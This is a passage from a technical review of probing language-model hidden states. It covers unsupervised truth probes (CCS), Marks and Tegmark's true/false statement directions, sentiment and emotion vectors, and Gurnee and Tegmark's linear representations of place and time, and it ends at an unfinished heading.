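The top two rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort questions into two groups but does not determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored it under both readings and kept the higher accuracy, so its score can never fall below 50%.

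The tests covered six models from 2019 to 2021 and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made each answer come up half the time, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. These averages leave out T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets. With T5, CCS scored 71.5% against 58.8% for asking, but with RoBERTa it was two points worse than asking. Changing the wording of the prompt moved the accuracy of CCS about half as much as it moved the accuracy of direct answers.

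Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They noticed that prefixes with correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the false answers in it. The result therefore may not show that a model's knowledge survives a misleading prompt.

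They also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two hidden states in each pair and splits the questions along the first principal component of those differences. It scored 70.1% without using the consistency loss, so most of the performance seems to come from the contrast pairs.

### The objection that CCS finds the most prominent feature

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that probes for properties other than truth can also minimize the loss. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, coded as 1 or 0. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe for even letter counts therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, just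 as a perfect truth probe would.

The theorem shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute the property from real hidden states, or training may not produce a probe that does. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model from 2022.

One experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On the original prompts, CCS, principal components and k-means clustering all separated positive reviews from negative ones. With the extra words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Principal components and clustering instead sorted the prompts by the added word, and CCS did so perfectly from many of its random starting points.

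This result is surprising because both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word. A direction that recorded only that word would give both texts the same value, and the loss would penalise it. The probe must have used a feature that combines the added word with the answer before it, so Chinchilla's hidden states evidently represent such combinations prominently.

A more natural distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may not represent her opinion, because checking whether "positive" or "negative" occurs twice would give the same answers.

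The results were more mixed when Alice's view was only implied. In the worked examples, she misclassified every text about a company because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, and nearly half of them gave her wrong answer on new company texts. Principal components and clustering mostly gave the correct answer.

Even ordinary prompt wording affected the label-free methods. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a preamble asking for literal, careful answers raised their accuracy on Chinchilla. Without labels, researchers cannot tell which prompt to use.

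Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the correct answers were still decodable, but the attempt to pick them out without labels failed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes step 3 as removing the most salient difference within each pair, which leaves CCS to find the next most salient one, whatever that is.

Later work uses unlabelled data only to refine a probe trained with labels. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a model the same input under different answering instructions, then remove from the probe the directions along which the model's hidden states change. On the reversed question "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", this raised the probe's AUROC from 0.650 to 0.802.

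### Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark used labels but took much more care over the statements. They wanted sentences that Llama-2 would almost certainly judge correctly and that differed in little besides truth. Each of their main datasets therefore has one topic and one sentence pattern:

- locations of cities, as in "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine";
- Spanish words and their meanings;
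- comparisons of two numbers, with "larger than" in one dataset and "smaller than" in another;
- the city and Spanish statements with "not" added;
- pairs of city statements joined by "and" or by "or".

Some choices in the datasets' design remove cues that a probe could exploit. False city statements name each country as often as true ones do, so a probe can't use an ending such as "China" to judge truth. Each half of an "and" sentence is true with probability 1/√2, and each half of an "or" sentence with probability 1 − 1/√2, so that the whole sentence is true half the time. The numbers run only from fifty-one to ninety-nine, because the model's internal spacing between small numbers was much wider and would have dominated the plots.

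For a harder test, they used three messier datasets from other researchers, including Azaria and Mitchell's company statements and a set of claims written by GPT-3, some of which were ambiguous.

### Locating the hidden states that matter

Before looking for a direction, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find which hidden states affect the model's judgement. The prompt contained two city statements, correctly labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the last statement true. They patched hidden states from the Toronto version into the Chicago version, one token and layer at a time, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) after each patch.

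In Llama-2-13B, three groups of hidden states raised this number. The first is over the city's name and probably encodes which city it is. The second is at the very end of the prompt and already encodes the model's answer, since decoding it directly gives words like "true". The third is over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark inferred that this third group stores whether the statement is true, and they used hidden states from its latest layer, layer 15, for the rest of the study.

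The patch shows that these states carry information that affects the model's true/false verdict, but it doesn't identify that information. A signal that Toronto and Canada are associated would have the same effect as a signal for truth. The location also varies between models, and in Llama-2-70B it depends on the type of statement. That model gathered information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words.

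### True and false in the principal-component plots

For their plots, Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2 the statements alone, without worked examples and without asking whether they were true. True and false statements separated along the top two principal components in the 13B and 70B models. The first component from the city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including some messier ones.

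The directions separating true from false statements did not always agree, and the disagreements varied with model size. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by wording, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each split into true and false, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, they split in the same direction.

The 13B model showed a similar progression across its layers. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association, which correlates with truth in statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in statements like "Paris is not in France".

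Simple geometry shows how two features could produce all three patterns. Let t be the shift in the hidden state that truth causes and a the shift that association causes. True and false affirmative statements then differ by t + a, and negated ones by t − a. The dot product of these two offsets is

(t + a)·(t − a) = ‖t‖² − ‖a‖²

The offsets point in broadly opposite directions if association has the larger effect, are at right angles if the effects are equal, and begin to line up if truth has the larger effect. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a matching pattern in Llama-3.1-8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. A probe trained on affirmative city statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 and correctly in the middle layers.

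### Is the direction only text probability?

Language models learn to predict probable text, and true statements are often more probable than false ones. A probe that seems to detect truth could therefore be measuring only how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark checked for this by correlating the truth of statements with the log probabilities that Llama-2-70B gives them.

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability |
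|---|---|
| City locations | 0.85 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 |
| City locations, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish words, negated | −0.89 |

The sign flips because "not" has little effect on which country the model predicts. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country with the highest probability is France.

They then built a dataset with no facts in it. An earlier model, LLaMA-13B, generated passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained to tell these endings apart did well on the Spanish statements, where probability and truth are positively correlated. It did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where the two are negatively correlated.

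This shows that a probability probe is not a truth probe. Showing that the truth probes do not simply measure probability requires evidence from statements where truth and probability conflict. Probes trained on number comparisons scored above 95% on the Spanish statements in the larger models, but a probability detector would do well there too. Better evidence is that adding negated city statements to the training data made probes more accurate on negated Spanish statements, where judging by probability gives the wrong answer.

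The result does not extend to truth probes in general. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test data in which truth conflicts with other properties. They found that many existing probes strongly tracked how likely a response was or whether it followed instructions.

### Truth, common belief and verifiability

Tests on simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from properties that go with it. Every true statement in Marks and Tegmark's main datasets is also widely believed and easy to check, so a probe for "commonly believed" or "verifiable" would score just as well. They acknowledge this and limit their claim to whether plain factual statements are true, which excludes correct answers to questions, sincerity and obedience to instructions.

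Testing whether a probe detects truth or belief requires statements on which the two differ, such as popular myths, and a model that has learned the facts behind them. More accurate probes would not settle the question. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concludes that truth probes probably capture an overlap between accepted belief and objective fact. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises another possibility, that probes capture what a person mentioned in the text would believe.

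*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a probe that distinguishes claims people believed in a past era from claims that were false for that era. This probe's direction is nearly orthogonal to a truth probe's, so the truth probe is not measuring what people believed in that era. The truth probe could still be measuring present-day belief or, as the paper acknowledges, coherence or likelihood.

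### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these probes have only two answers, so they must call every statement true or false, even one about a place that the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third label, defined by what the model absorbed in training, K. For a statement φ and thresholds ζ and ξ:

- φ is true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ;
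- φ is false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ;
- φ is neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

The definition distinguishes what the model knows from what the researcher knows. A researcher can check on a map that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never included the name Bissau has no basis for classifying the statement as true or false.

Researchers rarely know what a model saw in training, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names to produce statements of the third kind, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They mixed these with real statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, in affirmative and negated forms, and tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

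Their method also does not assume that the last token holds the truth value. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until the word "Latvia". A first classifier scores the tokens, and the method marks as positive only the high-scoring tokens in the part that determines the truth value. A second classifier learns to separate these from all the other tokens. They train one linear probe this way for each of the three labels and combine the probes. A calibration step then returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

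Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a way to abstain. The three-way probe did better on held-out statements. Part of its advantage may come from detecting unfamiliar words, since every invented statement contains made-up names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are stand-ins for missing knowledge and need further validation.

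They also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not opposites, and concluded that models do not represent truth and falsehood along a single axis. The third class complicates that inference. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3), so that the first axis represents truth and the second unfamiliarity. The mean of the true statements minus the mean of the rest is (1.5, −1.5), and the same calculation for the false statements gives (−1.5, −1.5). These directions are at right angles, even though true and false statements are opposites along the truth axis.

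## Reading sentiment and emotion from hidden states

Researchers read sentiment from a language model six years before Marks and Tegmark looked for truth in Llama-2. Sentiment is the attitude a text expresses, favourable or unfavourable. The writer of a favourable review may be thrilled, relieved or grateful, so a direction that separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones may be only one axis in a larger space of emotions.

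### A single unit for sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, a design that predates the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. At each step, the network read one byte (about one character), updated a state of 4,096 numbers and predicted the next byte. Training used no sentiment labels.

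To find out what the state contained, they ran labelled sentences through the trained model and fitted logistic regression to its final state. They penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. On film review sentences the classifier scored 91.8%, against a previous best of 90.2%, and it needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat every earlier result.

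Most of the sentiment information came from one of the 4,096 units. On a separate set of IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values formed two clearly separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on this value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, while a classifier using all the units reached 92.88%. A unit is the simplest kind of direction, with a weight of 1 on one coordinate and 0 on the rest. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit's value while the model was writing reviews, the reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, depending on the value they chose.

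The unit was less accurate on text further from its training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With the full dataset, the model's state gave 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggested that the model, trained on product reviews, had learned little about hospitality or location, and that it gave too much weight to a review's last few sentences.

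### Five directions from one template

A transformer's design doesn't favour any one coordinate of the hidden state, so a property is more likely to be spread over many of them. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia. They filled in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with two positive words or two negative ones, and recorded the hidden state at the adjective.

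They then found a direction θ in five ways. The first three were difference in means, logistic regression and the first principal component. The fourth, K-means, sorts the hidden states into two clusters without labels and uses the line between the cluster centres as the direction. The fifth, distributed alignment search, swaps the component along θ between a positive review and a negative one, and adjusts θ until the swap changes the predicted next word as much as possible.

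The table gives results for directions that Tigges and colleagues fitted in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The last two columns come from tests on other text.

| Method | Cosine with difference in means | Cosine with the trained direction | Web-text tokens labelled correctly | Negated words that changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1 | 0.87 | 80% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.87 | 89% | 100% |
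| First principal component | 0.95 | 0.80 | 81% | 78% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 0.73 | 78% | 96% |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.87 | 1 | 86% | 96% |

Tigges and colleagues interpret the five directions as noisy versions of one direction. The five agree far more than chance would predict, since a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any of them. But the agreement is only partial, because a cosine of 0.73 is an angle of 43°, and only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. All five also came from the same few dozen adjectives, so they would all reflect any other property that correlated with sentiment in that list.

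#### Labelling ordinary web text

A direction fitted to film adjectives might not represent sentiment in other text. Tigges and colleagues therefore projected tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, onto the K-means direction. They divided the range of projections into 20 equal bins, drew 20 tokens from each, and had GPT-4 label every token positive, neutral or negative in its context. Negative labels dominated one end of the range, positive labels the other, and neutral labels the middle.

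The accuracies in the table cover only the highest and lowest 0.1% of projections. Tokens at these extremes are usually emotive words, but the accuracies don't measure how many emotive words have middling projections. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and the human check on them was cursory. The directions found by logistic regression and difference in means are only about 8° apart, yet their accuracies differ by 9 points, so a small rotation can change which tokens end up at the extremes.

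#### The change of sign under negation

In the first layer, the sentiment direction mostly reflects the word itself. "Doubt" and "fail" have negative projections there, even in "Don't doubt it" and "You never fail", but the projections become positive after a few more layers. Tigges and colleagues compared the first layer with the tenth on 27 negated phrases and found that the sign changed in 78% to 100% of them, depending on the method used to find the direction. The median change was more than twice as large along the trained direction as along the difference in means.

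No static word embedding could do this, so the later layers must combine the word with its context, at least for short, explicit negations.

### Sentiment stored on commas and names

Tigges and colleagues also found that the model stores sentiment on tokens that don't themselves express it, such as commas. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories about two people with opposite tastes, for example one who hates parties and one who loves them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to complete "John feels very". Attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, drew mainly on the comma after "John hates parties" and copied information from it to the second mention of "John" and to the word "feels".

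To test how much the commas mattered, the researchers patched in values from a story with the opposite preferences and measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". They froze the attention pattern so that the model could not attend to other tokens instead. Patching the whole phrase with its comma reduced the gap by 75%. Patching only the words reduced it by 38%, and only the commas by 37%.

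The punctuation mattered more when the preference was further back in the text. With no text in between, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between, it had 1.15 times the effect.

Real film reviews gave a similar result. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, then removed the sentiment component from every token. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Removing the component only from the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full drop, even though the reviews had not been constructed to place commas after emotive phrases. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

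Marks and Tegmark had found that Llama-2 stores information about a whole statement at its full stop. Together, the two findings make punctuation a sensible place to apply a probe. They also mean that a high projection at a comma can reflect the clause before it.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

*Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studies 171 named emotions, rather than just good and bad, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reconstructs that paper's four-step procedure to repeat it on an open model.

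1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. Each story must convey its emotion without using the word for it.
2. The model under study reads the stories. The researcher averages its hidden states from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
3. For each emotion e, the researcher averages over its stories to get μ_e and subtracts the mean over all emotions, μ̄. Every emotion covers the same topics, so differences between topics largely cancel.
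4. The model also reads emotionally neutral dialogues. The researcher finds the principal components that explain half of the variation in those hidden states and removes them from each emotion vector.

With these components as the columns of a matrix U, the vector for emotion e is

v_e = (I − UUᵀ)(μ_e − μ̄)

Step 4 cleans the vector, which could otherwise respond to features of the text unrelated to emotion. Hollowell checked 300 of the newly generated stories by hand. All but two clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used its name.

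Sofroniew and colleagues then ran principal component analysis on the 171 vectors. The first component accounted for about 27% of the variation and ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, a scale psychologists call valence. The second accounted for about 14% and roughly followed arousal, from calm to agitated. For the 45 emotions that had human ratings from 1977, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with rated valence and the second 0.66 with rated arousal. The analysis did not use the ratings, so this match is better evidence that the vectors are organized by valence and arousal than a probe trained to predict the ratings would be.

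#### What the vectors respond to

Similar emotions have similar vectors. In Gemma-2-27B, the open model that Hollowell used, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987. The vectors also respond to emotional passages in ordinary text, but they are poor at picking out single words. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for the token with the highest projection onto each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". For random directions, the figure was about 66%.

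The name of the emotion appeared in 148 of the top-ranked documents but was the highest-scoring token in only nine. Many of the numerals came from a chat dataset that replaces people's names with placeholders such as "NAME_1". These peaks could be a quirk of the placeholders or another case of emotion stored on names and punctuation, and Hollowell's measurements are not enough to tell which.

### Valence recurs in open models, arousal less reliably

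Several groups have looked for the same two axes in models that anyone can inspect.

| Study | Model | Emotions | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma-2-27B | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Apertus-8B, stories by Apertus | 171 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
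| | Apertus-8B, stories by Gemma | 171 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B, stories by Apertus | 171 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B, stories by Gemma | 171 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The first two rows use a layer fixed in advance. Van der Ben and colleagues report the best layer for each condition, which makes their results look somewhat better. Even so, valence clearly carries over to other models. It is already partly present in Gemma-2's static embeddings, before any layer has run.

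The arousal correlation depends on which stories the models read. Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemma and Apertus-8B each write a set of stories, then had each model read both sets. Both models' arousal correlations were at least twice as high on Gemma's stories. Since Apertus-8B also did better on Gemma's stories than on its own, the difference can't be explained by models understanding their own writing best. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories contain more signs of agitation, but they didn't test this.

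How well a component tracks arousal also depends on how many emotions the analysis includes. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1-8B from labelled texts. The first component tracked valence with a correlation of up to 0.89, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. When Hollowell reran the Gemma-2 analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, the median arousal correlation on the second component dropped from 0.67 to 0.43. Because of this drop, and because the axis appeared only in later layers, Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated.

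Arousal may still be encoded across several components. When Sun and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to several of them together, the correlations rose to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. But such a regression can fit a lot of noise when there are only 27 emotions, so their test on 44,728 single words is more informative. In that test, the valence axis had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings and the arousal axis only 0.23. They note that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word does not supply.

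A weak correlation between the first component and valence doesn't show that valence is missing either, since valence can move to a later component. In Gemma-4-E4B, van der Ben and colleagues saw this correlation fall almost to zero by layer 18 on Apertus's stories, while the pattern of similarities among the emotions hardly changed.

The choice of method can affect results more than the choice of model. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares how 21 emotions relate to one another in small models from five families, and reports rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between families. Within a single model, however, vectors taken while the model was writing agreed at only 0.02 to 0.03 after changes to details such as the layer, the token position and the number of prompts. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language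 Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses stories and pictures of six emotions, and finds that changing the source of the material altered the relations among the emotions more than changing the model did. Valence was again steadier than arousal.

### One direction, or one axis among several

If hidden states represent both valence and arousal, a sentiment direction depends on which emotions the training examples express. In a made-up example with valence as the first coordinate and arousal as the second, excitement is (1, 1), contentment is (1, −1), anger is (−1, 1) and sadness is (−1, −1). If all the favourable training reviews are excited and all the unfavourable ones are sad, the difference in means is (2, 2), which separates them perfectly. But contented and angry reviews all have a projection of 0 on this direction, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. A training set with all four emotions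 in equal numbers would give (2, 0), which is a pure valence direction.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between emotion and sentiment directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. They took vectors for eight emotions from labelled online comments and subtracted the average of the four negative ones from the average of the four positive ones to get a valence direction. They compared this with a sentiment direction, the difference in means between positive and negative film reviews or tweets.

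The cosine between the sentiment direction and valence was at first only 0.04 to 0.23, probably because a single component that explained over 99% of the variation in neutral text was also present in the emotion vectors. Removing that component raised the cosine to between 0.55 and 0.72. The square of the cosine is the share of the sentiment direction that lies along valence, roughly 30% to 51%. The space spanned by all eight emotion vectors covered 41% to 67% of the sentiment direction, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size. Valence therefore accounts for most of the overlap between sentiment and emotion, but a third or more of the sentiment direction lies outside the emotion space.

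That remainder could be noise, features of film reviews or tweets, or kinds of approval that the eight emotions miss. A probe on the full hidden state classified tweets with 92% to 93% accuracy, compared with 89% to 91% for a probe on the eight emotion scores, so the remainder has some predictive value. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) used no sentiment labels. It took the first principal component of nine average hidden states, one per emotion, which ranked film-review sentences with an AUROC of 0.772 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.828 for a supervised classifier.

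*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) studies pairs of positive and negative texts that describe the same event in different tones or for different audiences. It finds a shared sentiment direction in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. After this direction is removed, the differences between the hidden states for positive and negative versions still vary systematically with tone and audience, including in held-out texts.

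Emotions may not lie on straight axes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) trained a classifier for each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the emotions formed a V, with neutral text at the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Human ratings have the same shape, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant states both tend to be high in arousal. Arousal then depends partly on distance from neutral, which no projection onto the valence axis can express. Choi and Weber consider the curvature modest enough for linear methods to remain useful.

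They also found that the variation was spread over many dimensions, about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B. Their distance measure may exaggerate the number of dimensions, because most pairs of emotions in that model were more than 90% separable, and points that are all about equally far apart need nearly as many dimensions as there are points.

In 2023, Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction might be the first principal component of several more specific directions, and that it would split under closer study. They added that a single sentiment axis and separate positive and negative directions can describe the same plane. If x is the direction for emotive words, whether positive or negative, and y is the direction for sentiment, then the positive direction is x + y and the negative one is x − y. Each pair can be computed from the other, so decoding alone cannot show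 which pair the model uses.

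## Reading places and dates from hidden states

Researchers can check a probe's predictions of places and dates against known coordinates and years, whereas people disagree about how pleasant or agitated an emotion is. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark made such checks to test whether Llama-2's hidden states encode locations and dates.

### Six lists of names

They compiled three lists of places and three of dated items.

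| Dataset | Items | Contents | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Cities, natural features and structures | Latitude and longitude |
| United States | 29,997 | Cities, counties, postcodes, colleges, landmarks | Latitude and longitude |
| New York City | 19,838 | Schools, churches, transport sites, public housing | Latitude and longitude |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | People who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 | Year of death |
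| Entertainment | 31,321 | Songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 | Release date |
| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 | Publication date |

Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, since the model might never have encountered them. They put the creator's name before each title because a title such as "It" is ambiguous on its own. About a quarter of the place names in the world dataset ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state.

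Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model, stored the hidden state of its last token at every layer, and used ridge regression to predict the coordinates or date from it. They kept all works by the same creator together in either the training or the test data, and did the same for buildings in the same New York complex. Otherwise a probe could have predicted a song's date from the singer's identity.

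### What the probes recovered

The table gives R squared on held-out items at a layer 60% of the way through the model. The nonlinear probe is a neural network with 256 hidden units.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| United States | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
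| Entertainment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports a similar pattern in DeBERTa-v2, an older model, where a linear probe for city coordinates stabilised around the twelfth layer. Scores were much lower for Pythia models than for Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less text, about 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2.

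Across the three Llama-2 sizes, the nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than about 0.02, and it scored almost 0.1 lower on the headlines dataset with the 7B model. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. The nonlinear probe's lower scores probably come from overfitting, so the comparison is less informative on the noisier datasets.

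A linear probe can also score highly when the hidden states don't lie along a straight line. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) work out how word vectors for years should be arranged if the rate at which two years occur together in text depends only on the time between them. Each principal component then traces a wave across the years, and they found this pattern in both word embeddings and language models. A linear probe can still recover the year from a weighted sum of these waves. Even a single wave can be close to linear over part of its range, since a straight line fits a sine curve from its lowest point to its highest with an R squared of 0.99.

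Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the prompts. Asking the 70B model for the latitude and longitude, or adding that a place was in New York, made almost no difference to the probe scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less. For headlines, adding a full stop and probing at that token improved the result, in line with what Marks and Tegmark found for true and false statements.

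### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result. The model might store only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then weight each direction by that country's average latitude, and its output would look like a map.

An example with six cities shows how well this works. Each city's hidden state has three numbers, one each for Norway, Italy and Kenya. Each number is 1 if the city is in that country and 0 otherwise.

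| City | True latitude | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 59.9 | 64.75 |
| Tromsø | 69.6 | 64.75 |
| Milan | 45.5 | 41.8 |
| Palermo | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Nairobi | −1.3 | −2.65 |
| Mombasa | −4.0 | −2.65 |

The probe's R squared is 0.98, although the hidden state does not distinguish Oslo from Tromsø or encode that Norway is north of Italy. The geography comes entirely from the researcher's labels. Testing the probe on other cities in the same three countries would not reveal this.

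Leaving a whole country out of the training data would test whether a probe has only learned where each country is. If it has, then with no Norwegian cities to learn from, ridge regression leaves Norway's weight at zero, and the probe places Oslo on the equator.

### Testing on held-out countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six datasets, holding out one block at a time. They measured proximity error because an error of 500 km matters more on the crowded east coast of the United States than in Siberia. The proximity error for Oslo is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to Oslo's real position than Oslo's own predicted position is. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. A second test held out one kind of item, such as all the natural landmarks or all the books. The figures are for Llama-2-70B.

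| Dataset | Block | Block in training | Block held out | Kind in training | Kind held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
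| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error for held-out countries more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5, so separate country directions cannot be the whole explanation. The probe tended to place a held-out country in the right direction from the centre of the map but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model has its own coordinate system and the probe memorises how to convert it to latitude and longitude.

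They call this weak evidence, because membership in larger groups could produce the same pattern. If the hidden state in the example also had a number for "Nordic", training the probe on Swedish and Danish cities would give that number a northern weight. The probe would then place Norwegian cities in the north even if the model stored no coordinates.

Probes generalized much better for dates than for places. Leaving a whole century of historical figures out of the training data raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Holding out a century is an easier test than holding out a country, since the training data usually covers the periods on both sides, but a probe that relied on a separate direction for each century would still have failed it. Results were worst for New York. With a borough held out, the 70B model's error was 0.433, not much better than guessing.

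The probes mostly worked on kinds of item they were not trained on, which suggests that cities and lakes share a direction for latitude. The main exception was entertainment, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put the held-out works in roughly the right order, so the error came mainly from a shift in the predicted dates. Gurnee and Tegmark note that songs, films and books are spread differently over the decades.

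They also trained probes on only the top principal components, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. These probes needed fewer components to rank items well than to predict their actual values. This fits the idea that the model has its own ordering of the items, which the probe has to learn to convert into actual values, although the top components mostly separated the different kinds of item.

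### How much the name gives away

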